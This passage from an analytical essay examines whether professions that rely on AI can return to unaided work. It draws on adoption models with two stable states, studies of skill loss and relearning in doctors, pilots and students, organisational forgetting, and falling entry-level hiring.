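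The return threshold is also independent of forgetting only if skill fades all the way to zero. If people keep a skill of 0.4 after years of AI use, as Frigerio and colleagues' version of the model allows, a holdout starts at 0.4. With ρ at 0.4, the weak-selection return threshold is then 0.57 instead of 0.29. Similarly, a population that took up AI only recently still has some of its old skill and can return at a higher b than one that has relied on AI for years.

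### Who still has the skill

Imagine two countries with 10,000 translators each. In both, 7,000 use AI, 6,000 are experts, the other 4,000 have no skill, and b is 0.6. In the first country, all 3,000 who work without AI are experts, as are 3,000 of the AI users. In the second, only 1,200 of those who work without AI are experts, and the other 4,800 experts use AI.

A survey of adoption and average skill would find no difference between the two countries. But the dividing line Lambiotte found in simulations with these values of b and adoption implies that the first country returns to unaided work and the second comes to rely completely on AI. In the first, anyone who looks at a non-user sees excellent work. In the second, the average non-user's work is worth 0.4, so AI at 0.6 looks better, and the 4,800 experts who use it are meanwhile losing their skill.

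AI users' skill affects the outcome because people who stop using AI bring their remaining skill with them. But in this example, a given amount of skill has about three times as much influence when a non-user has it as when a user does, or about five times as much if skills fade twice as fast.

The spread of skill among the non-users matters too. The least skilled are the most likely to take up AI, and when they leave, the average skill of those who remain goes up. With 70% of people using AI at the start, Lambiotte compared several ways of predicting which state each simulated population would reach:

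| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 71.4% |
| Average skill of the whole population | 85.6% |
| Average skill of each group | 87.8% |
| Average skill of each group, and the spread among non-users | 96.7% |

Average skill is therefore a useful but fallible guide to whether a real profession could still go back to working without AI. It would be better to test the people who don't use AI and those who have only just started.

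### How a temporary advantage can become permanent

In the model so far, translators only copy colleagues, so a population of experts would never discover AI, however good it was. Lambiotte therefore lets translators experiment. In the main version, a translator who is reconsidering has a 2% chance of choosing at random. If translators reconsider weekly, each one experiments about once a year.

This modest amount of experimenting narrows the range in which both states are stable from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. Return becomes easier because new holdouts keep appearing. Adoption also becomes easier, partly because some non-users have recently tried AI and lost skill, which makes working unaided look less attractive. With a 0.5% chance of choosing at random, the range is 0.40–0.91.

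Suppose that b is 0.6 and few people use AI. A supplier cuts its prices, which raises b to 1.2, and later puts them back up. Lambiotte simulated this 20 times for each length of price cut, with 10,000 people and a 2% chance of experimenting. When the cut lasted 15 weeks, the population always went back to working mostly unaided. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30% of the runs still had high adoption 400 weeks after prices returned to normal, and when it lasted 17 weeks, all of them did.

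The price cut has to last long enough for AI to spread from a small minority and for its new users to lose their skill. This critical duration is longer when skills fade more slowly, ranging from 11 weeks at four times the standard speed to 37 weeks at a quarter of it. It is also longer when people experiment less, because AI starts from a smaller minority. With a 0.5% chance of choosing at random, it is about 24 weeks and the cutoff is less sharp. The cutoff would presumably be even less sharp in a real profession, where people differ and prices change at different times for different customers.

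These weeks are only an illustration. If translators reconsidered once a month, and relearned and forgot correspondingly slowly, the 17 weeks would become 17 months. In either case, to trap people, a price cut has to last about three times as long as skills take to adapt. A free trial of a few weeks would not trap people whose skills take years to fade, but five years of subsidised prices might.

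Lambiotte also raised b slowly from 0.1 to 1.2 and then lowered it, and the results show how hard it would be to tell hysteresis from lag. When the rise took about two years, adoption passed one half at a b of 1.11 on the way up and 0.19 on the way down, a gap of 0.92. The true gap between the thresholds is 0.34, so most of the gap an observer would see is lag. Slowing the change reduced the gap to 0.41, but at that speed, with people reconsidering weekly, the rise alone would take 70 years.

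### How much depends on the assumptions

Lambiotte does not fit the model to any data, so thresholds such as 0.32 are not forecasts. The more important question is whether a more realistic model of people and AI would still have two stable states and a wide gap between the thresholds.

Experimenting can remove the gap. If people have a 2% chance of choosing at random, the two-state range closes once ρ reaches about 8.5. If ρ is 11.5, the upper estimate from the Gallup data, this model predicts no hysteresis.

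The range is also narrower when AI works better in skilled hands. A translator whose language skills have faded may miss the AI's mistakes, so their AI-assisted work gets worse too. Lambiotte represents this by adding a fraction of the user's skill to the value of AI-assisted work. In a version with a little crowding and a 2% chance of experimenting, the range is 0.24 wide when skill adds nothing, 0.14 when AI users benefit from a fifth of their skill, and 0.05 when they benefit from two fifths. Caosun and Aral find something similar for a single worker. If experts gain more from AI than novices do, a worker who loses skill has less reason to use it, so they cut back and recover, and everyone ends up at the same skill level. Return is therefore more likely to be hard for tasks in which the AI's output is equally good whoever uses it.

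Exactly how people imitate each other seems to matter less. When they copy only colleagues who are doing better, the range in the same version is 0.20 wide instead of 0.24. A core of highly skilled non-users then remains, because they would start using AI only through a random experiment.

The model also assumes that every translator is equally likely to look at every other, and that all of them learn at the same speed. In real life, people who give up AI might share an office or join the same association, and would mostly see each other's work. They would be less tempted to go back to AI, though AI users would notice them less often. By the time AI users did notice them, they would be better translators, so clustering should make the population's return easier.

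The most important assumption may be that nobody plans ahead. A holdout in the model gives up after about two weeks because they happened to look at a colleague with better translations. They don't consider that five weeks of practice would restore most of their skill, and that they would then produce better work than the AI for the rest of their career.

For someone who does consider this, the return threshold is κ/(κ + δ), the same as for a single user with foresight. It has the same form as the weak-selection threshold, with the discount rate, δ, replacing the rate of giving up. At a relearning rate of 0.2 a week, someone who discounts the future by 10% a year would go back as soon as b fell below 0.99, whereas the imitators wait until it falls to about 0.3. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from how people decide, and an employer could close most of it by asking everyone to practise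 for a couple of months.

That would work less well if relearning took years. At Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, imitators who held out for two years on average would need b to fall below 0.38, but even someone with foresight would wait until b fell to 0.75.

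## How fast skills are lost and how fast they come back

The models in the last two sections used relearning rates from a fifth of the missing skill per week to 0.3 per year. Nobody had measured either rate in people who had relied on AI. Relearning speed partly determines how bad AI must get before people give it up, so it matters which rate is closer to the truth for a radiologist or a translator.

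Researchers have studied skill loss much more than recovery, and some of the best-known results on "deskilling" are not about losing a skill. Suppose a translator who has been using AI produces a poor translation without it. The translator may have trained with AI from the start and never learned to do better, may have lost access ten minutes ago and be too annoyed to try very hard, or may once have been good and got worse through lack of practice. All three would fail the same test, but only the last has lost a skill through atrophy and could relearn it.

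### Learning less with AI

In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, high-school students who practised with a plain chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than those of classmates without AI, but afterwards scored 17% worse. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the chatbot was helping. Students who used the version that gave hints got practice grades 127% higher, with no detectable harm to their learning.

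Experienced people can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. They learned less about the new library, but nothing suggests that they became worse programmers.

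Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked. The groups that mostly handed over the coding or debugging averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz, while those that asked for explanations or put conceptual questions averaged 65% to 86%. The highest-scoring group let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. However, the six groups had only 26 people between them, and because each person chose how to work, the best scorers may simply have been the most curious.

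*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other experiments, which point in both directions. In one by Barcaui, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In another, Contractor and Reyes of Middlebury College found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it.

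Writing may be unusually easy to learn from AI. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones unaided than people who had practised without it. In their third experiment, people who looked at an AI-written letter without practising did as well as those who had practised with the tool. A good cover letter shows the reader most of what there is to imitate, whereas the answer to a fraction problem does not show how anyone reached it.

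A similar explanation may apply to customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied agents whose software suggested replies during customer chats. The agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour with the software. When it went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, and those who had used it longer had gained more. The AI supplied examples, the agents decided what to send, and many of them were new to the job. The result is good evidence against rapid skill loss in that kind of work, but it may not hold for agents who let the software answer by itself.

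How much people learn may also depend on who controls when the AI helps. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which learners who could get help whenever they wanted learned less than those who got it at times set by the system. Advanced players in the study were as prone to over-reliance as beginners.

Outside randomised experiments, it is hard to know whether AI use slows learning or whether slow learners use more AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked, but participants chose whether to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI went with slower improvement among programmers with no link to the teams for two elite contests,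 but not among those with a link. This difference could arise because AI harms the weaker programmers, or because the contests select people who use AI to practise more.

All of these people were still learning. Their results matter for the supply of future experts, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how fast its current radiologists will lose skill.

### Giving up sooner

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

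| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and solving three was easier with a chatbot. This removed 26% of the people without AI but 3% of those with it, so more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they decided whom to leave out using a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

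People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so forgetting probably doesn't explain why those who had used AI solved fewer problems. In each experiment, their extra skipping was about half as large as their shortfall in solving, so up to half of the shortfall may come from not attempting problems they could have solved. The rest may come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves.

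In the second experiment, people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked it for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the chatbot. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but the participants had again chosen how to use the chatbot.

Liu and colleagues suggest that after seeing AI solve a problem in seconds, people find ordinary work slow and tiring. They fear this effect could build up over months of daily use. But they tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect could equally have worn off within hours. Even a brief effect could matter to someone trying to give up AI, because the first hour of unaided work would feel worse than it really is.

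### Did the colonoscopy doctors lose a skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence that experts lose a skill they already have. The study covered 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

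Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms made almost no difference.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors did 795 unaided colonoscopies in the earlier period and 648 in the later one, and the later count excludes the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, some of which were presumably unaided too. They were therefore getting about as much unaided practice as before. The average doctor had also done only about 40 to 60 colonoscopies with AI by the end of the study, which seems too few to weaken a skill built up over 2,000 procedures.

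Budzyń and colleagues instead explain it by saying that people who get used to the software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. A doctor who expects the screen to flag a growth may search less carefully, even when the software is off. That would be bad for patients, but it is a change of habit that the doctor might be able to correct as soon as someone pointed it out.

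The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The researchers did not know why about 40% of the later patients had been referred. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, which would have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

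Even with the AI software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period, compared with 28.4% before they had the software. The difference could be chance. If it isn't, either the doctors had become so careless that the software could not make up for it, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The second explanation seems at least as plausible.

Much of the fall in detection rate came from a few doctors. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell furthest at centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, in which more ordinary months follow a few unusually good ones.

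If the doctors did miss more adenomas, the missed ones were probably small. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. This is relevant to the second premise because losing the ability to find small growths matters less than losing the ability to find dangerous ones.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have been redirecting their attention, because a doctor who relies on the software to spot growths can concentrate on getting a clear view of the whole bowel. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI off and track unaided performance separately. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for better trials.

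### Follow-ups in Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years after it put detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms. As in Poland, the doctors worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

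Three years is a much longer test than three months, but doctors might have improved even more without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter from Oxford researchers, suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. But a doctor is unlikely to overlook half of all invasive cancers, so the rooms may have received different patients despite an attempt to match them. The comparison also concerns how well doctors work with AI, not their unaided skill.

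Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing the fifth premise by taking the AI away and continuing to measure performance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

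| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI. The less experienced doctors look better in the last column than in the first, but their later patients were older and more likely to have symptoms, and the improvement almost disappears after adjusting for these differences.

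Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. That difference could explain why the two results conflict, but Pedersen and colleagues did not test anyone without AI during the middle phase, so the Norwegian doctors may have lost some skill and recovered it, or never lost any. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so perhaps they took little notice of it.

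The Norwegian data can still put a rough limit on how much loss could have lasted. Suppose the experienced doctors had suffered a loss as large as the Polish estimate by the time they stopped using AI. The best estimate is that an average of about a fifth of that loss remained over the following months, but the margin of error allows for up to about three quarters. A loss of that size is therefore unlikely to have lasted in full, though recovery could have been slow.

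### Skills that people stop practising

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur (not the economist W. Brian Arthur, who wrote about lock-in) and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 studies of skills that people had learned and then stopped using completely. Krakauer reports that they found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of people fresh from training would outperform the average person who hadn't practiced for a year. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that reward accuracy than on tasks that reward speed.

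A loss measured in standard deviations doesn't show how much of the skill has gone. For trained typists, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations is about 3 words per minute if the standard deviation of their speeds is 2 words per minute, but 21 words per minute if it is 15.

The earlier estimate of the persistence ratio used a half-life of 48 days from the same meta-analysis. Krakauer fitted a curve that levels off, so 48 days is the time it takes for half of the eventual loss to happen, and the skill that remains need not be near zero. If people keep a good part of what they knew, returning to unaided work is easier than that estimate implied.

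These studies also measured loss from the end of training. Someone with 20 years' experience probably declines more slowly than someone who finished a course last month. People who delegate to AI also usually still see the task, so a radiologist who checks the software's readings gets some practice, though perhaps not at searching an unmarked scan.

Airline pilots are a better comparison, because they spend years supervising automation that does what they once did by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they reported rarely practising. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising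 instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

Hand-flying skills can also fade. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who get few chances to fly by hand, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Neither of these studies tested the same pilots before and after years of using automation, so they cannot show how fast skills decline.

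This pattern is worrying because the work people now delegate to AI is mostly cognitive. After a long break, a translator would still be able to type but might be worse at judging whether a clause is ambiguous. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a case that fits the pattern. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, which was not AI, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

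### Relearning is faster than learning

People can relearn something faster than they first learned it, even when they seem to have forgotten it. Psychologists call the difference savings. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus describes learning lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, then timing how long he took to relearn them later. After a day, relearning took about a third less time than the original learning, and after a month about a fifth less.

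Because people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, a test of unaided skill can make them look further from recovery than they are. An accountant who cannot remember how to close the books by hand may need only an afternoon with the old manual. Fast relearning is also a reason to doubt Park and colleagues' assumption that learning nearly stops when skill is close to zero. That assumption may be reasonable for a complete beginner without a teacher, but someone who used to have the skill can improve quickly from an equally low score.

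People retain useful skills better than meaningless syllables. In *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill*, Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people on a difficult tracking task that resembled flying an aircraft by radar. After breaks of up to two years, people had lost very little of the skill, and they made up the loss within the first few minutes of practice.

Knowledge can also last for decades without use. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore*, tested more than 700 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. Most of the forgetting happened in the first three to six years. Their remaining knowledge then stayed about the same for roughly another 25 years, although few had used Spanish much. If translators' skill declines in a similar way, it levels off well above zero, and a translator who gives up AI starts from that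 level.

Professional rules give a rough idea of how long experts think retraining takes. Under US rules, an airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days can requalify by making three under supervision, in an aircraft or an advanced simulator. The UK's Health and Care Professions Council, which registers radiographers among others, asks people who have been out of practice for two to five years to spend 30 days updating their skills and knowledge. After more than five years, it asks for 60 days.

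A 60-day requirement is about 12 working weeks. At the faster of the relearning rates used earlier, 0.2 per week, someone would recover 91% of their lost skill in that time. At the slower rate, 0.3 per year, they would recover only 7%. If the council's rule is roughly right, a professional who was once competent relearns at a rate closer to the faster one. But the council wants people to be safe to practise, which may be well below their old standard, and they can spend up to half of the time on private study. The rule also wasn't written for people who had delegated their work to AI for years.

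| Skill | Time away or reliance | What is known about recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Steering in a tracking task | Up to two years away | Minutes of practice |
| Taking off and landing an airliner | More than 90 days away | The US rule asks for three supervised attempts |
| Clinical work in regulated UK professions | Two years or more away | The regulator asks for 30 to 60 days |
| Finding growths in a colonoscopy | Several months with AI | No significant deficit in the months after AI |
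| Tracking an aircraft's position and spotting instrument faults | Years of automation | No measured recovery time |
| Translation, diagnosis or programming judgement | Years of AI delegation | No measured recovery time |

Movements thus seem to come back within minutes or hours, and professional competence after a long absence perhaps within a few months. No one appears to have measured recovery of the judgement that people are now handing to AI. Chatbots capable of such work are recent, so few people could yet have relied on one for a decade.

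Short outages cannot show how fast people relearn skills. When the customer-support software failed, its absence showed how well agents could work without it, but it came back before they had time to relearn anything. Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do unaided, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Adding a few months without AI to such a study, with weekly tests, would provide the missing data on how fast skills come back.

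### People who never had the skill

People who learned a job with AI have no earlier unaided skill to recover, so they would need full training to work without it. Colonoscopy gives an idea of how long that could take. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after an initial 300 colonoscopies. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors did about 95 each in each of the first two phases, whose midpoints were about 11 months apart. At that pace, 300 would take nearly three years. An experienced doctor who had become careless might need only a few weeks of paying attention to recover.

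The experiments on students and programmers matter more for a return to unaided work than their small size suggests, because someone who delegates from the beginning can score the same as a lapsed expert on an unaided test but need years longer to become competent. A hospital that tests only current performance could not distinguish these two kinds of doctor.

A profession can come to relearn a skill more slowly even if nobody forgets it any faster. Suppose that in one department, former experts need three months to regain their skill, while people who trained with AI need three years to learn it. Each year, 4% of the original staff leave and are replaced by people who trained with AI. When the department first adopts AI, returning to unaided work would take each person three months. After ten years, 40% of the staff have never worked unaided, and the average has risen to about 16 months.

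## Staff, training posts and organisational knowledge

A translation agency has twelve translators, and two of them retire every year. The agency doesn't replace them because it now sends its contracts to an AI system. After six years, nobody there can translate a contract. The twelve former employees still have the skill, but the agency would have to recruit a new team to translate without AI again.

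Hiring new translators would not restore everything the old team knew. One translator knew that a particular client's lawyers reject the usual word for "warranty". Another knew which entries in the shared glossary were wrong, but had never corrected them because everyone else in the office knew too.

### The cost of dismissing and rebuilding a team

Even if the agency could hire equally good replacements, the cost of dismissing people and recruiting again would separate the two thresholds. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed this for firms that enter and leave a market. Because a firm can't recover the cost of either move, the price at which it enters is higher than the price at which it leaves.

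The same reasoning applies to a firm choosing between a team and an AI system. Suppose the team costs £1.0 million a year, dismissing it would cost £0.3 million, and rebuilding it would cost £0.6 million. The firm spreads each one-off cost over three years and ignores interest. Dismissing the team adds £0.1 million a year to the cost of AI, so the firm switches only when AI costs less than £0.9 million a year. Rebuilding the team adds £0.2 million a year to the team's cost, so the firm goes back only when AI costs more than £1.2 million a year. At any price in between, the firm keeps whichever it already has.

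A rise in the price of AI has the same effect here as a fall in the stand-alone benefit, b. The example therefore has two thresholds, even though no one loses skill and no one else's choices affect the firm. The gap between them is modest, though, and depends on how far ahead the firm looks. If the firm spread the costs over nine years, the thresholds would be about £0.97 million and £1.07 million.

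A firm can also avoid the dismissal cost by not replacing staff who leave. It would then move to AI as soon as AI cost less than £1.0 million, but would still return to using staff only if AI cost more than £1.2 million.

Uncertainty about future prices usually widens the gap, because waiting a year can save the firm from an expensive mistake. Suppose AI now costs £1.25 million a year, and next year the price will settle at £1.55 million or £0.95 million with equal probability. Rebuilding the team immediately would cost £3.6 million over three years, including wages. Waiting a year would cost £3.5 million on average over the same period, because the firm would rebuild only if the price rose. So it waits, although the price is already above £1.2 million. A firm that still has its team has a similar reason to delay switching to AI.

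| Price of AI next year | Switches to AI below | Returns to a team above |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | £0.90 million | £1.20 million |
| £0.30 million higher or lower, with equal chances | £0.78 million | £1.30 million |

Dixit found that the gap between the prices at which a firm enters and leaves a market can be large even when the one-off costs are small. In an example with larger costs, a firm must pay four years' running costs to enter and nothing to leave, and the interest rate is 2.5%. If the price never changed, the firm would enter at a price of 1.1 times its running costs and leave at 1.0. If prices typically move by about 10% a year, Dixit's equations give thresholds of 1.47 and 0.77. In a later article, *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit uses this reasoning to explain why firms often operate at a loss for long periods.

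*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* confirms that larger one-off costs tend to widen the gap, but finds that the effect of volatility depends on how prices move, with established firms more likely to leave when price changes last longer. A hospital that thinks a tripled AI price is permanent will start hiring sooner than one that expects a price war next year.

These calculations assume that rebuilding the team costs the same however long it has been gone. That is probably too optimistic, since organisations also lose knowledge over time.

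### How quickly organisations forget

Manufacturers usually need less labour per aircraft as they build more of them. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found that the labour Lockheed needed for each L-1011 TriStar airliner rose again after production slowed in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, or nearly 40% a year. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by a fifth, an old rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing, a year's loss raises the labour needed per aircraft by only about 17%.

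Other studies have found less forgetting. Peter Thompson (2007) re-examined American shipyards of the Second World War and found that they lost knowledge much more slowly than earlier researchers had thought. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied a car plant that added a second shift after production began. The new shift soon had about as few defects as the first, even though its workers had missed the early months. Most of the plant's accumulated knowledge was evidently in its equipment and procedures.

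Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, studied strikes, including one at Lockheed's L-1011 factory. According to the Minneapolis Fed, costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. Managers and supervisors had taken over the strikers' work on the production line, so people who understood the process were always there. A strike is also much shorter than a slump in orders, and the strikers come back. The result suggests that a small group can preserve a lot of knowledge. If the translation agency had kept two of its twelve translators in practice, it would probably have kept far more than a sixth of what the team knew.

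Tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down, is harder to preserve in manuals. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers used judgement to decide, for example, whether a small change to a tested bomb would stop it from working. They had learned this judgement over years of designing and testing alongside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designing and testing stopped for a generation, a country would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if it still had the documents.

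Britain took more than five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build its first atomic bomb, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which had built one in little more than two years. Britain also had less money and had to make its own plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge can explain only part of the delay.

Sometimes even the original workers did not know which step was crucial. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had struggled to resume making a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank. The plant had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by a year. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended, without the workers knowing it, on an impurity that the modern plant was removing.

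### Rebuilding a submarine yard

Britain's Astute submarine programme shows how much trouble an organisation can have after losing most of a team. *Learning from Experience* (2011), which John Schank and colleagues at the American research institute RAND wrote for the UK Ministry of Defence, traces what went wrong.

In the decades after its first nuclear submarine, Britain built 26 of them, nearly all at a yard in Barrow that employed more than 13,000 people. After the Cold War ended, the government scaled back and delayed its plans for the next class. It signed a contract for three Astute-class boats in March 1997, almost 20 years after British engineers had designed the previous class. The yard's workforce fell to about 3,000, and the remaining designers divided their time between Astute and two surface-ship projects.

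Earlier craftsmen had worked from drawings with little detail, using their own experience to decide how to build from them. Many of them had left, as had people who knew how to organise such a complicated build. Many suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped. The ministry had cut its staff overseeing the work at the yard from about 50 to four. When the extent of the problems emerged in August 2002, the programme was more than three years late.

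In 2003, the ministry brought in about 100 designers and managers from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. They set up the design software, helped produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways to fit out hull sections. One of them eventually ran the project. The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract. The National Audit Office reported that the first boat was 57 months late, and estimated in 2009 that the contract would cost £1.35 billion (53%) more than the original price.

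The gap in orders was only one cause of the overrun. The ministry had given responsibility for the design to a contractor that had never designed a submarine. The new design software added labour, although everyone had expected it to save some. The contract also rewarded the yard for installing pipes and cables before the design was ready, so workers later had to rip some of them out. RAND does not estimate how much each cause added to the overrun, so we can't tell from the total how much the lost knowledge cost. Schank and colleagues think planners should have foreseen the cost of the gap and weighed it against the cost of keeping the yard in work, but they don't conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap.

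Britain recovered the ability to build nuclear submarines, so the loss was not strictly irreversible. But it had help from an ally that had never stopped building them. A single hospital that wants to give up AI is in a similar position, because it can recruit radiologists from hospitals that still do their own readings. If every hospital had delegated its readings to AI, there would be nobody to recruit.

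### Fewer jobs for beginners

Organisations can shrink a profession by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. This seems to be happening in the United States in work that AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and divide them into five groups.

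Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people did not start leaving exposed jobs more often, so the gap comes from hiring.

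Job advertisements show a smaller change in the same direction. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. The United States also has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people never being hired, and say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

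Call centres, where many people in poorer countries get their first office job, are shrinking too. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-on-year falls since 2009. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, although entry-level openings are a problem there too. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better translation may make it easier to trade labour between countries. If so, some of the jobs and know-how lost in one country would reappear in another.

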